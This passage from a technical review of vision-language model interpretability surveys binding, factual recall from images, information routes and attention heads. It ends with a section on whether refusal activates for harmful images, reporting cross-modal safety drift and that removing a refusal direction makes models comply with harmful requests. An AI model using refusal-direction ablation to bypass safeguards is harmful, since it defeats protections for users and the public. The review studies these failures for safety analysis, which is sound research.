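Both strategies give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of prompts that separate them, and Buzeta and colleagues adopted the method. In this example, each prompt lists what four people love:

| Place in the list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
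| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers save the hidden state at the last position of the second prompt and patch it into the first. If that state contains "second in the list", the model answers "jam". If it contains "Ann", the model answers "ale". If it contains a pointer to the answer word itself, a third strategy called reflexive, the model answers "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

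Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three strategies in nine text-only models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They approximate the score of the answer in pair $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs that the positional, symbolic and reflexive strategies point to, and the weights $w$ are fitted to the model. (They call the symbolic strategy "lexical".) The positional term is a bell curve that also favours neighbouring pairs and is widest in the middle of the list. The other two terms each pick out one pair exactly.

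In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this formula matched the model's output probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A version that used only position scored 0.44, worse than assigning every pair the same probability. In the middle of a 20-entry list, the positional strategy accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers.

### A small model trained on text, then on images

To control the training, Buzeta and colleagues built a 12-layer transformer and trained it on the text version of the coloured-shapes task, with at most eight objects per list. The model scored 100% on lists of up to eight objects but averaged only 37.2% on longer ones.

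They then continued training the same model with pictures of the shapes in place of the written list. A frozen encoder and a trained projector supplied the image tokens, while the items and the question stayed in text. They next trained it on a mixture of 20% image tasks and 80% text tasks, and finally on text alone with a larger vocabulary. The researchers state that no stage used more than eight objects. Accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

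A picture can fill 196 positions, so the model might have improved just from processing longer inputs. To test this, the researchers inserted 100 meaningless tokens between the pairs in a written list and blocked attention to them.

| Training | Accuracy beyond eight objects | Standard error | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% | 4.0 | Positional |
| Text, then noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 | Mostly positional |
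| Text and images | 69.5% | 3.3 | Symbolic |
| Text and images, then noise tokens | 83.6% | 2.1 | Symbolic |

All four text-only runs used positional binding, while the image-trained runs used symbolic binding with all three encoders. Buzeta and colleagues argue that the strategy changed because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position in the sequence is no longer a useful guide.

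They also blocked attention between particular words to see which links the model needed. The table compares a text-only run with an image-trained run that used the same random seed. Each number is the drop in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Blocked link | Text only | After image training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape in the list to its colour | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Colour in the question to the same colour in the list | 0.84 | 0.12 |
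| Later mention of a shape to its first mention | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Item to the shape beside it | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Answer position to the question | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Answer position to the item | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last four links matter in both models, but they carry places in one and colours in the other, so image training seems to have modified them. It may have built the first link. Blocking that link had no effect in the text-only model, where a linear classifier could read a shape's colour from the state at the shape word at most 4% of the time. After image training, the classifier succeeded at least 94% of the time in every layer after the first.

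### How much the images contributed

The rise from 37.2% to 69.5% overstates the effect of the images. According to the paper's appendix, image training started from the model already trained with noise tokens, which scored 57.5%. The gain from there is 12 points, only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. The comparison between the two models that finished with noise tokens is stronger evidence, since their scores differ by 26 points, or about 3.7 standard errors.

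The image-trained model also had extra training on text, some before the images and some after. Before the images, the researchers trained it on written lists to name the shape that went with a colour and the colour that went with a shape. Linking colour and shape directly helps with this task, so the text training alone might have produced the new link. Comparing the model with a copy that went through all the text stages but never trained on images would show how much the images added. Blocking the new link in the model as it was just before image training would show whether the link was already there.

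Even if the images caused the change, the reason may differ from the one Buzeta and colleagues give. An encoder's vector for a patch of a red circle can already contain both colour and shape. A model trained on such vectors could learn to look for the colour at the shape's position, and would then need only one copying step to arrange a written list the same way. The researchers ask whether text with artificially shifted positions could produce symbolic binding without images.

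The order of training may matter too. Pang and colleagues kept training their small model on text throughout, and it learned to count stones in pictures largely separately from how it counted characters in text. Buzeta and colleagues trained their model only on image tasks during one stage, so nothing in that stage rewarded it for keeping its old way of handling written lists. This could explain why visual training changed text processing in Buzeta and colleagues' model but mostly added a separate route in Pang and colleagues' model.

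### The balance in released models

Buzeta and colleagues applied the same intervention to three generations of Qwen models. At the layer where patching had the largest effect, they divided the strength of the symbolic signal by that of the positional signal. The table lists these ratios beside average accuracy on the harder retrieval task.

| Generation | Ratio: text-only | Ratio: VLM | Accuracy: text-only | Accuracy: VLM |
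|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.383 | 1.499 | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 | 1.819 | 2.463 | 48.2% | 63.5% |

All the ratios are above 1, so symbolic binding was already the stronger of the two strategies in the text-only models. If these were the only strategies, its share would rise from 58% to 60% in Qwen2, from 55% to 56% in Qwen2.5 and from 65% to 71% in Qwen3. Visual training shifted the balance between two strategies the models already had, which fits modification of existing circuitry. The small transformer instead replaced one strategy with the other.

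The researchers give no margins of error for the ratios, and the two smaller changes could be noise. The ratios also don't match accuracy well. The ratio rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, but accuracy on the harder task rose by only 0.2 points in Qwen2, compared with 5.4 in Qwen2.5. The text-only Qwen3 also has a higher ratio than either of the older VLMs. The text-only ratio rose by 0.601 from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, almost as much as the 0.644 between Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL, so large shifts toward symbolic binding evidently don't require images.

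The ratio may also depend on the prompt. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added more filler sentences between list entries, the symbolic strategy weakened and the positional one grew slightly stronger. A ratio measured on a compact list may therefore not reflect how the models handle much longer texts.

Blocking individual links would have taken too much computation in models of this size, so Buzeta and colleagues trained linear classifiers instead. In all three generations, a shape's colour was easier to read at the shape word in the VLM than in the text-only model. They take the low readability in the text-only models as confirmation that those models rely on position. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with their ratios, which are better evidence because they come from an intervention.

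### Other differences between the Qwen models

The models in each pair differ in much more than visual training. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that the VLM started from the pretrained Qwen2.5. Buzeta and colleagues compared the VLM with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had its own instruction training. This is therefore more like comparing two models trained separately from the same base than comparing one model before and after visual training.

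Qwen2.5-VL also trained on plain text alongside images, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that the language model's weights could change at that stage. Longer inputs are a less likely explanation for this pair, because Qwen2.5 had already trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024), the same length used in Qwen2.5-VL's last phase.

For Qwen3, training on longer inputs is a serious alternative explanation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes about 35 trillion tokens of training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then hundreds of billions on sequences of 32,768. Qwen3-VL was trained on about another trillion tokens at 32,768 and 100 billion at 262,144. Its developers raised the share of plain text in the 32,768-token stage to improve the model's understanding of long texts. The longest prompts in the retrieval test contain 800 short sentences, or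 roughly 5,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B had trained on inputs of that length, but much less than the VLM had.

After pretraining, Qwen3-VL's developers also trained its language model to imitate a stronger model, using only text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* credits this step for the small VLMs' results on text benchmarks. It also lists scores for Qwen3-4B-2507, a later text-only version of Qwen3-4B:

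| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-4B-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.0 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 19.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 48.4 | 60.9 | 63.0 |

The text-only update improved at least as much as the VLM did. None of these benchmarks measures retrieval from long lists, but the comparison suggests running the retrieval task and the binding intervention on all three models. If Qwen3-4B-2507 also became more symbolic, visual training would not be needed to explain the change in the VLM. The first LLaVA would allow another check. Liu and colleagues tuned it only on examples about images, so added plain text could not explain any shift in binding from its base model.

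### Binding inside pictures

Research on pictures suggests that VLMs use position to bind what they see, which is evidence against the idea that images push models away from positional binding in general. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how VLMs distinguish a red square and blue circle from a blue square and red circle. They found that the models bind colours and shapes through spatial indices, which mark where an object is regardless of what it is, and they traced the models' binding errors directly to failures of these indices.

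The two groups use "symbolic" in nearly opposite senses. Buzeta and colleagues use it to mean matching by content, such as "red", while Assouel and colleagues use it to mean using a label independent of content, as a variable $x$ can stand for any number. A spatial index is closer to what Buzeta and colleagues call positional.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VLMs bind objects using signals about their order. The main signal comes from the image encoder, and a secondary one forms in the language model. Amplifying these signals corrected binding failures on natural images. Much of the machinery for visual binding may therefore lie outside the language model, so better visual binding does not by itself imply new circuitry inside it.

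These findings don't contradict the experiment on written lists, because a model could bind by place in pictures and by content in text. But they weaken the argument that position is useless for images. In the coloured-shapes task, a model could locate the red patch and the circle, then check that the two places match. Running the paired-prompt intervention on Buzeta and colleagues' small model, with pictures as input, would show whether that model does this.

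### When visual training makes text ability worse

Not all VLMs show the gains seen in the Qwen models. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) compares Llama 3 and Mistral before and after training on visual instructions. Accuracy fell on most language datasets, with the largest losses on GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). The only exception was Mistral's score on CommonsenseQA. Buzeta and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLaVA-style training improved or damaged text performance depending on the language model, with losses in mathematical reasoning.

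The training data seem to explain part of the difference. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) describes the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. It cites the VLMs NVLM and InternVL 2.5, whose developers mixed high-quality plain text into visual instruction training and improved both text generation and performance on images. The Qwen developers also mixed in text, so the retrieval gains may come as much from that text as from the images.

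*Locate-then-Merge* also tried to recover the lost text ability by putting the original language-model weights back into the VLMs. Accuracy on visual datasets fell sharply for both Llama 3 and Mistral. The projectors may have fit the original weights poorly, as in Iskandar and colleagues' test with LoRA removed, so the drop does not necessarily mean that training had built new visual functions.

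## Recalling facts about something pictured rather than named

A VLM can be asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. If the question names the tower, the model can use the mechanism for looking up facts that it learned from text. If the question instead shows a photograph and says "this landmark", the model must also recognise the tower, and it may do so too late for the lookup to work. Many VLMs do worse with the photograph, even when they can name the landmark in it.

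### How a text-only model finds the country

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) summarises earlier research on how text-only models recall such facts. Early and middle MLP layers add information associated with the tower, such as its city and country, to the residual stream at the positions of its name. Attention heads at the last position then extract the requested attribute, which raises the score of "France".

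This works only if the model identifies the subject of the question before the relevant MLP layers run. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes the same constraint in text-only models on two-step questions, such as who is married to the singer of a certain song. Lower layers identify the singer, and upper layers use the result. If the singer is identified too late, the remaining layers may not contain the facts about the marriage. When the researchers copied states from later layers back into earlier ones, the model often answered correctly, so it had the fact but had completed the first step too late to retrieve it.

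### Accuracy with a name and with a photograph

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, collected 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two factual questions about each subject. They asked each VLM to name the subject of every picture and kept only the pictures it identified correctly. They then asked it the factual questions, once with the name and once with the picture.

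| VLM | Landmarks: named | Landmarks: pictured | All subjects: named | All subjects: pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.2% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP | 48.6% | 25.0% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP | 45.9% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 65.5% | 53.4% | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 48.9% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 43.3% |

A failure to recognise the subject cannot explain these gaps. When asked for the spouse or parent of a pictured person, the VLMs often named the pictured person instead. That person's identity had evidently reached the answer position without the requested fact.

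Qwen2-VL's average gap is small, but the gap varies widely by category. The model lost 12.5 points on celebrities and gained 16.8 on paintings, where seeing the picture probably makes some answers easier to guess. The rows also cover different sets of subjects, since Qwen2-VL recognised 3,143 and LLaVA-1.5-7B only 925.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) added the comparison with text-only models in *Too Late to Recall*. They tested 14 VLMs on 1,000 questions each about pictures from Wikipedia, again discarding pictures that the VLM could not identify. They gave the text-only models the name of what was pictured instead of the picture. The table shows some of the results, with the scores when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

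| VLM | Text-only model, named | VLM, pictured | Text-only model, with reasoning | VLM, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |

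Eleven of the 14 VLMs scored lower with the picture. Nine of the 14 were compared with a separate text-only model, and eight of those did worse than that model. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. The text-only model is also not always the one the VLM was built from. LLaVA-1.5's developers started from Vicuna, but Venhoff and colleagues compared it with the chat version of Llama 2.

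This comparison alone cannot distinguish a VLM that lost facts during visual training from one that kept them but can't recall them from a picture. Cohen and colleagues' VLMs answered many more questions correctly when given the name, so most of those facts had survived visual training.

### Whether recognition comes too late

Venhoff and colleagues propose that image tokens become recognisable as a particular thing only in the middle layers, after the MLP layers that look up facts have already run. If so, the model would be reusing its existing lookup circuit, but recall would fail because the circuit gets its input too late. Visual training would have left that circuit intact and not built a replacement.

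To find which layers matter for recall, researchers added noise to the name or to the image tokens and used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer's MLP and attention blocks contributed to the change in the output. In all the text-only models tested, two groups of layers had high estimated contributions: early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last position. In three LLaVA models, only the second group did. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups, whether the input was a name or a picture.

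The researchers computed these scores on questions the VLMs had answered correctly, so the LLaVA models can answer some questions without relying much on the early layers. Later layers may also store some facts, or the picture may reveal the answer.

To test the proposal causally, Venhoff and colleagues took the early MLP outputs that a text-only model computed at the name and patched them into the corresponding LLaVA model. For each pair of models, they used 100 questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the VLM had not. Patching corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random.

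The comparison favours the main method. The researchers chose each position by estimating where the patch would do most to make the VLM give the text-only model's answer, which was always correct for these questions. They also reported the best range of layers for each model. Because the patched outputs may already contain "France", the experiment shows that later parts of the VLM can extract a fact from them, but not that the VLM's own early layers could have supplied it.

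Patching late image states into earlier layers, which had helped little with factual recall in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, corrected only 13%.

Venhoff and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the pictured object from the hidden states at the question's tokens in each layer. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high throughout. These results show when information about the object reaches the question's tokens, but the object may be recognisable at the image positions much earlier.

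Cohen and colleagues replaced the image tokens' states in LLaVA-1.5-7B with those from a picture of something else, one layer at a time, to find when those states stopped affecting what the model named. With replacements up to layer 14, the model always named the new subject, even though by then it had had many layers to process the original. The answer switched to the original subject at about layer 20 of 32. This suggests that the information that decides the answer leaves the image positions late.

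They then held the image tokens in their early-layer state until layer 20, so that the language model could read them but not process them further. When the tokens were held at their input state, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP still identified almost half of the subjects it normally recognised, and the version with CLIP identified over 30% of its own. For these subjects, the encoder and projector had supplied enough information for recognition before the language model's first layer.

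Cohen and colleagues compared subjects that the model could identify from the first five layers with the rest. If timing were the whole problem, the subjects identified early should have a smaller gap between named and pictured questions.

| LLaVA-MORE version | Identified | Named | Pictured | Gap in points | Pictured as a share of named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 59% |
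| CLIP | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 55% |
| SigLIP | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 56% |
| SigLIP | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The gap between accuracy with the name and accuracy with the picture was slightly larger for subjects identified early. As a share of accuracy with the name, accuracy with the picture was slightly better for those subjects, but the loss was still large. Identifying the subject early therefore isn't enough to prevent the loss. The image positions may hold the tower's identity in a form that later layers can use for naming but the early MLP layers can't use for lookup, in which case the format is as much of a problem as the timing.

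Written reasoning can avoid both problems, because once the VLM has written "Eiffel Tower", the name is ordinary text that every layer can process from the start. Reasoning raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37% and closed almost the whole gap for Pixtral-Large, but it did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is good evidence that the lookup machinery still works in the two VLMs that improved, since they need only a name to use it.

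### Models that seem to avoid the problem

The VLMs with the smallest gaps had much more training on images. Venhoff and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training used over 4 trillion tokens. They class Gemma 3 as trained on images from the beginning, and its 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions showed no gap.

Training on that scale could make recognition happen earlier by improving the encoder or projector, or by changing the language model's early layers so that they turn image tokens into a form the lookup layers can use. Only the last of these would count as modification or construction inside the language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL benefited from a training scheme that also tunes the encoder. Training the encoder and projector on a similar amount of data with the language model frozen would show whether the language model has to change.

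The lack of a gap may also be partly misleading, because the VLM may have learned additional facts during its long training. It could therefore match the text-only model and still fail to recall some of what it learned. Written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28% to 43%, while its text-only counterpart reached 35%.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) later found many such failures in both models. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, they tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on Cohen and colleagues' questions. On 14% to 21% of them, the VLM recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. Another 37% or so stayed wrong even with the name, so missing facts were the more common cause of error. Vo and colleagues did not retest the questions that the VLM got right from the picture, and it might have got some of those wrong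 with the name. Errors in both directions could cancel out in an average, as they may have for Gemma.

*GraphSeer* (2026) reports a smaller gap in a more recent model, Qwen3.5-27B. The model answered 6% of the questions from the photograph and 8% with the name on one benchmark, and 11% and 14% on another. It named the pictured subject in only 35% and 47% of cases, respectively, so recognition was also a serious limit. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) likewise attributes most errors to misrecognition in VLMs that reason before answering. This result fits the timing account, because a model that writes down the right name no longer has to look up the fact from the picture.

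Paraselli and colleagues found that even VLMs that use the early lookup layers for pictures can respond very differently to pictures and names. They told each VLM something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then gave it either the tower's name or its photograph and asked for the country. The table shows how often each VLM gave the remembered country instead of the one implied by the prompt.

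| VLM | Named | Pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2% | 55.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8% | 98.9% |

To explain the difference, the researchers disabled MLP layers at the positions of the name or image, five at a time. This made the remembered answer much less likely for pictures but had little effect for names. In Gemma and Qwen, the early layers mattered most for pictures, which supports the view that these VLMs use the early lookup for pictures. When the researchers stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the remembered answer became much more likely. Restoring the MLP outputs from the ordinary run largely removed this effect. The false statement therefore normally suppresses the lookup for a name, but hardly does so for a picture.

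Paraselli and colleagues conclude that VLMs recognise the picture too late for the false statement to suppress the lookup. Replacing the image tokens' first-layer states with late-layer ones brought the answers close to those for names. But lateness is an incomplete explanation if recognition comes early enough for the early MLP layers to retrieve the country. The tower's image tokens may be good enough for lookup but too unlike the words "Eiffel Tower" for attention to connect the two. This is supported by another of their tests, in which the VLMs accepted the false statement more often when it referred to the tower through the same photograph. A different photograph of the same subject had a weaker effect.

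### Routes from the picture to the answer

Even when a VLM recognises the tower early, that information still has to reach the last position. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes. In the direct route, information moves straight from the image tokens to the last position. In the text-mediated route, it moves first to the question's tokens and from there to the last position.

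They ran a VLM on two pictures with the same question and different answers, then patched states from the second run into the first. For a group of positions at one layer, the restoration score is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the second picture's answer: $p_1$ in the ordinary run on the first picture, $p_2$ in the run on the second, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ in the patched run. A score of 1 means that the patched states were enough to produce the second answer as confidently as the second picture would.

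They also patched all the question's tokens in every layer at once. The model then had information about one picture at the image positions and about another at the question's tokens. The first column below shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer followed the question's tokens on natural photographs. The other columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after blocking attention along one route.

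| Task | Answers following the question's tokens | Last position can't read the image | Question can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of one object | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model normally uses the direct route to name objects and the text-mediated route to judge spatial relations, but the route also depends on the picture and the prompt. The model used the direct route to judge the position of a single shape on a plain background. Listing possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming toward the text-mediated route.

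Blocking the direct route did not reduce accuracy even on object naming, because the model switched to the other route. Disabling a part can therefore show what a VLM is able to do without showing what it normally does. When researchers use ablation to look for new circuitry, a part that training built might look unnecessary if an older part can take over.

Salazar and colleagues did not test factual recall. If the tower's identity stays at the image positions, as it does when the model names an object, the lookup would have to happen there or at the last position. If the identity moves to the word "landmark" in the question, the lookup could happen at that word, but only if the move comes early enough. Running their patching test on the country question would show which route the identity takes and whether LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL differ. Salazar and colleagues say their analysis does not address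 how the routes emerge during training.

### When the picture contradicts a remembered fact

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that let a VLM answer from memory when the picture suggests something else. They used 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry is in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. On the second question, accuracy across five VLMs fell from 92–96% with ordinary pictures to 18–56% with recoloured ones.

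Using patching at the last position, the researchers classified between 2.5% and 4.8% of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, as important for resolving the conflict between memory and the picture. When they disabled the heads that promoted the requested kind of answer, 68–96% of the correct answers based on memory switched to the colour in the picture, while only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the visible colour changed. They conclude that VLMs follow the picture by default and need these heads to override it.

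Some late attention heads add the answer word directly, while others control what information the model uses. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, many of the heads pay less attention to the image when the question asks about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they keep attending to the image but copy different information from it. MLP layers had weaker effects, perhaps because the researchers intervened only at the last position, and a text-only model normally does most of its lookup at earlier positions.

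The circuit is not specific to colours. On a small set of other strange scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, a new search found most of the same promoting heads. Disabling these heads changed 38–59% of answers from memory and 4–14% of answers about the picture.

But the two questions differ in wording as well as in the source of the answer, so some heads may respond to the word "usually". The researchers also searched for heads by keeping the question the same and changing the picture. Disabling the heads they found this way changed up to 41% of answers about the visible colour, so vision depends more on particular heads than the first result suggests.

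*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), an earlier study of recoloured pictures, found that predictions decoded from successive layers begin with the remembered colour and switch to the visible one later. Lietzow and colleagues' patching suggests the opposite order, with visual information taking effect first. The two methods need not agree, because a state can favour "red" when decoded directly even though its contents would not determine the final answer.

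These results may be compatible with Paraselli and colleagues' finding that pictures make VLMs rely more on memory. In that study, the picture only identified the subject and the false information came from text, whereas the picture of the blue strawberry itself supplies the conflicting information.

Neither result shows that visual training built the heads. The heads that retrieve "red" for a strawberry may have already retrieved it in the text-only model whenever a story mentioned a blue strawberry. Lietzow and colleagues could test this by running text prompts through the language models that LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma were built on.

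### Tracing a circuit in Gemma 3

Patching whole layers or heads leaves open what the parts represent. For Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, the aim was to trace individual features from the picture to the answer in Gemma-3-4B-it. They trained a transcoder for each MLP layer. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but instead of rewriting a hidden state it learns to reproduce what the MLP layer does to that state:

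$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders turns the model into a network of features that people can try to interpret. The researchers kept only the 48 most active features at each position.

They then built an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible answers. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

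$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top} J_{s \to t}\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the vector it adds and $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the pattern that activates $t$. The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ describes how the layers between them pass the vector on, with attention patterns held at their values for that prompt. The researchers removed weak connections, examined which texts and pictures activated the remaining features, and grouped similar features by hand.

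Researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", then suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the answer changed to match Earth. This is causal evidence that the features identify the planet, though the researchers made the change in the version of the model with transcoders and inspected the results qualitatively.

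One of their cases resembles factual recall more than counting. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers, Gemma outputs "five". The graph suggests that the encoder's output strongly emphasises "hand" and that features for hands then activate features for "five". Features for "six" end up no more active than those for unrelated numbers. The model also has features for counting objects in an image, but the association between hands and five outweighs them. A remembered fact can therefore override the picture even when the question is not about what hands are usually like.

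Yang and colleagues report that features responding to both the sight of something and its meaning appear only from around layer 20 of 34. Earlier features mostly respond to one kind of input, although Wybitul and colleagues found shared directions in the same model at layer 1. If a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and its name also first activate shared features around layer 20, the early layers that look up facts would need separate features for the photograph. Tracing how the model answers the question about the tower's country, once from the photograph and once from the name, would show whether such features exist. Venhoff and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 recalls facts equally well from pictures and names, so either it differs from the smaller version or lookup does not require a shared feature.

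Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) followed up on the same model in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. They found that transcoders identified relevant image patches better than SAEs did. Removing patches that the transcoders highlighted had almost no effect when the question was unrelated to the picture, such as one about the capital of France. Properties of the graphs predicted whether an answer was hallucinated, but only modestly, with a score of 0.68 where chance is 0.5.

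An attribution graph shows which features a finished model uses, but not when it acquired them. The model could have learned the link from "hand" to "five" from sentences about hands, from captions or from both, and the graph would look the same. Yang and colleagues also trained their transcoders on a mixture of text and images, so finding a feature that responds to both does not show that the original text-only model had it. If Gemma 3 was trained on images from the beginning, there is no text-only model to check.

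LLaVA-MORE would allow a better test, because the text-only Llama-3.1 is available. Researchers could train transcoders on both models and trace how each answers the country question when given the name, then how LLaVA-MORE answers it when given the photograph. If the photograph activated lookup features that Llama-3.1 already used for the name, visual training would have reused them. Features found only in LLaVA-MORE might have been built during visual training.

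## Whether refusal activates on harmful images

Developers train chat models on text to refuse harmful requests. If image tokens use the circuitry that a language model learned from text, a VLM built on such a model should also refuse when the harm is in the picture rather than the words. Refusal is therefore a good test of reuse, and many VLMs fail it. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the words made the harm explicit, but only 53.3% of the time when a harmless-sounding question became harmful in combination with a picture.

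### Refusal in text-only models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the user's instruction and the model's response. At each of these positions and each layer, they subtracted the average state for harmless instructions from the average state for harmful ones:

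$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state for instruction $t$, and each set $D$ contains 128 instructions. The researchers then used further examples to choose the vector that controlled refusal best and changed other behaviour least. Adding this vector to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing its direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, so refusal depends on it.

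Later research found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports groups of up to five independent directions that all control refusal, as do their combinations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks an ability. But adding any of these directions had much the same effect, so the different kinds of refusal seem to share a core mechanism.

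The most relevant refinement for images is the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction's tokens and another for refusal at the tokens that follow. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

### Why a VLM might answer anyway

When a VLM complies with a harmful request that includes a picture, it may not have recognised the harm, it may have recognised the harm without this triggering refusal, or visual training may have weakened refusal for all inputs, including text. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

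| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM does not recognise the harm in the picture | Ask it what the picture shows, or look for the harm in its hidden states | It cannot name the harmful content, and its states do not contain it |
| The VLM recognises the harm, but refusal does not start | Give it the same content as a caption and as an image | It refuses the caption and answers the image, although it can describe the image |
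| Visual training weakened refusal | Give the same text requests to the VLM and its base language model | A VLM with a tuned language model refuses less than its base model, and one with a frozen language model does not |

If the VLM fails to recognise the harm, the encoder or projector may be at fault, and the language model's refusal circuit may never have received the input it needs to activate. If the VLM recognises the harm but does not refuse, the circuit is intact but image input does not reach it in a usable form. Of these three results, only weakened refusal would mean that visual training had modified the circuit.

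### The same content as a caption and as an image

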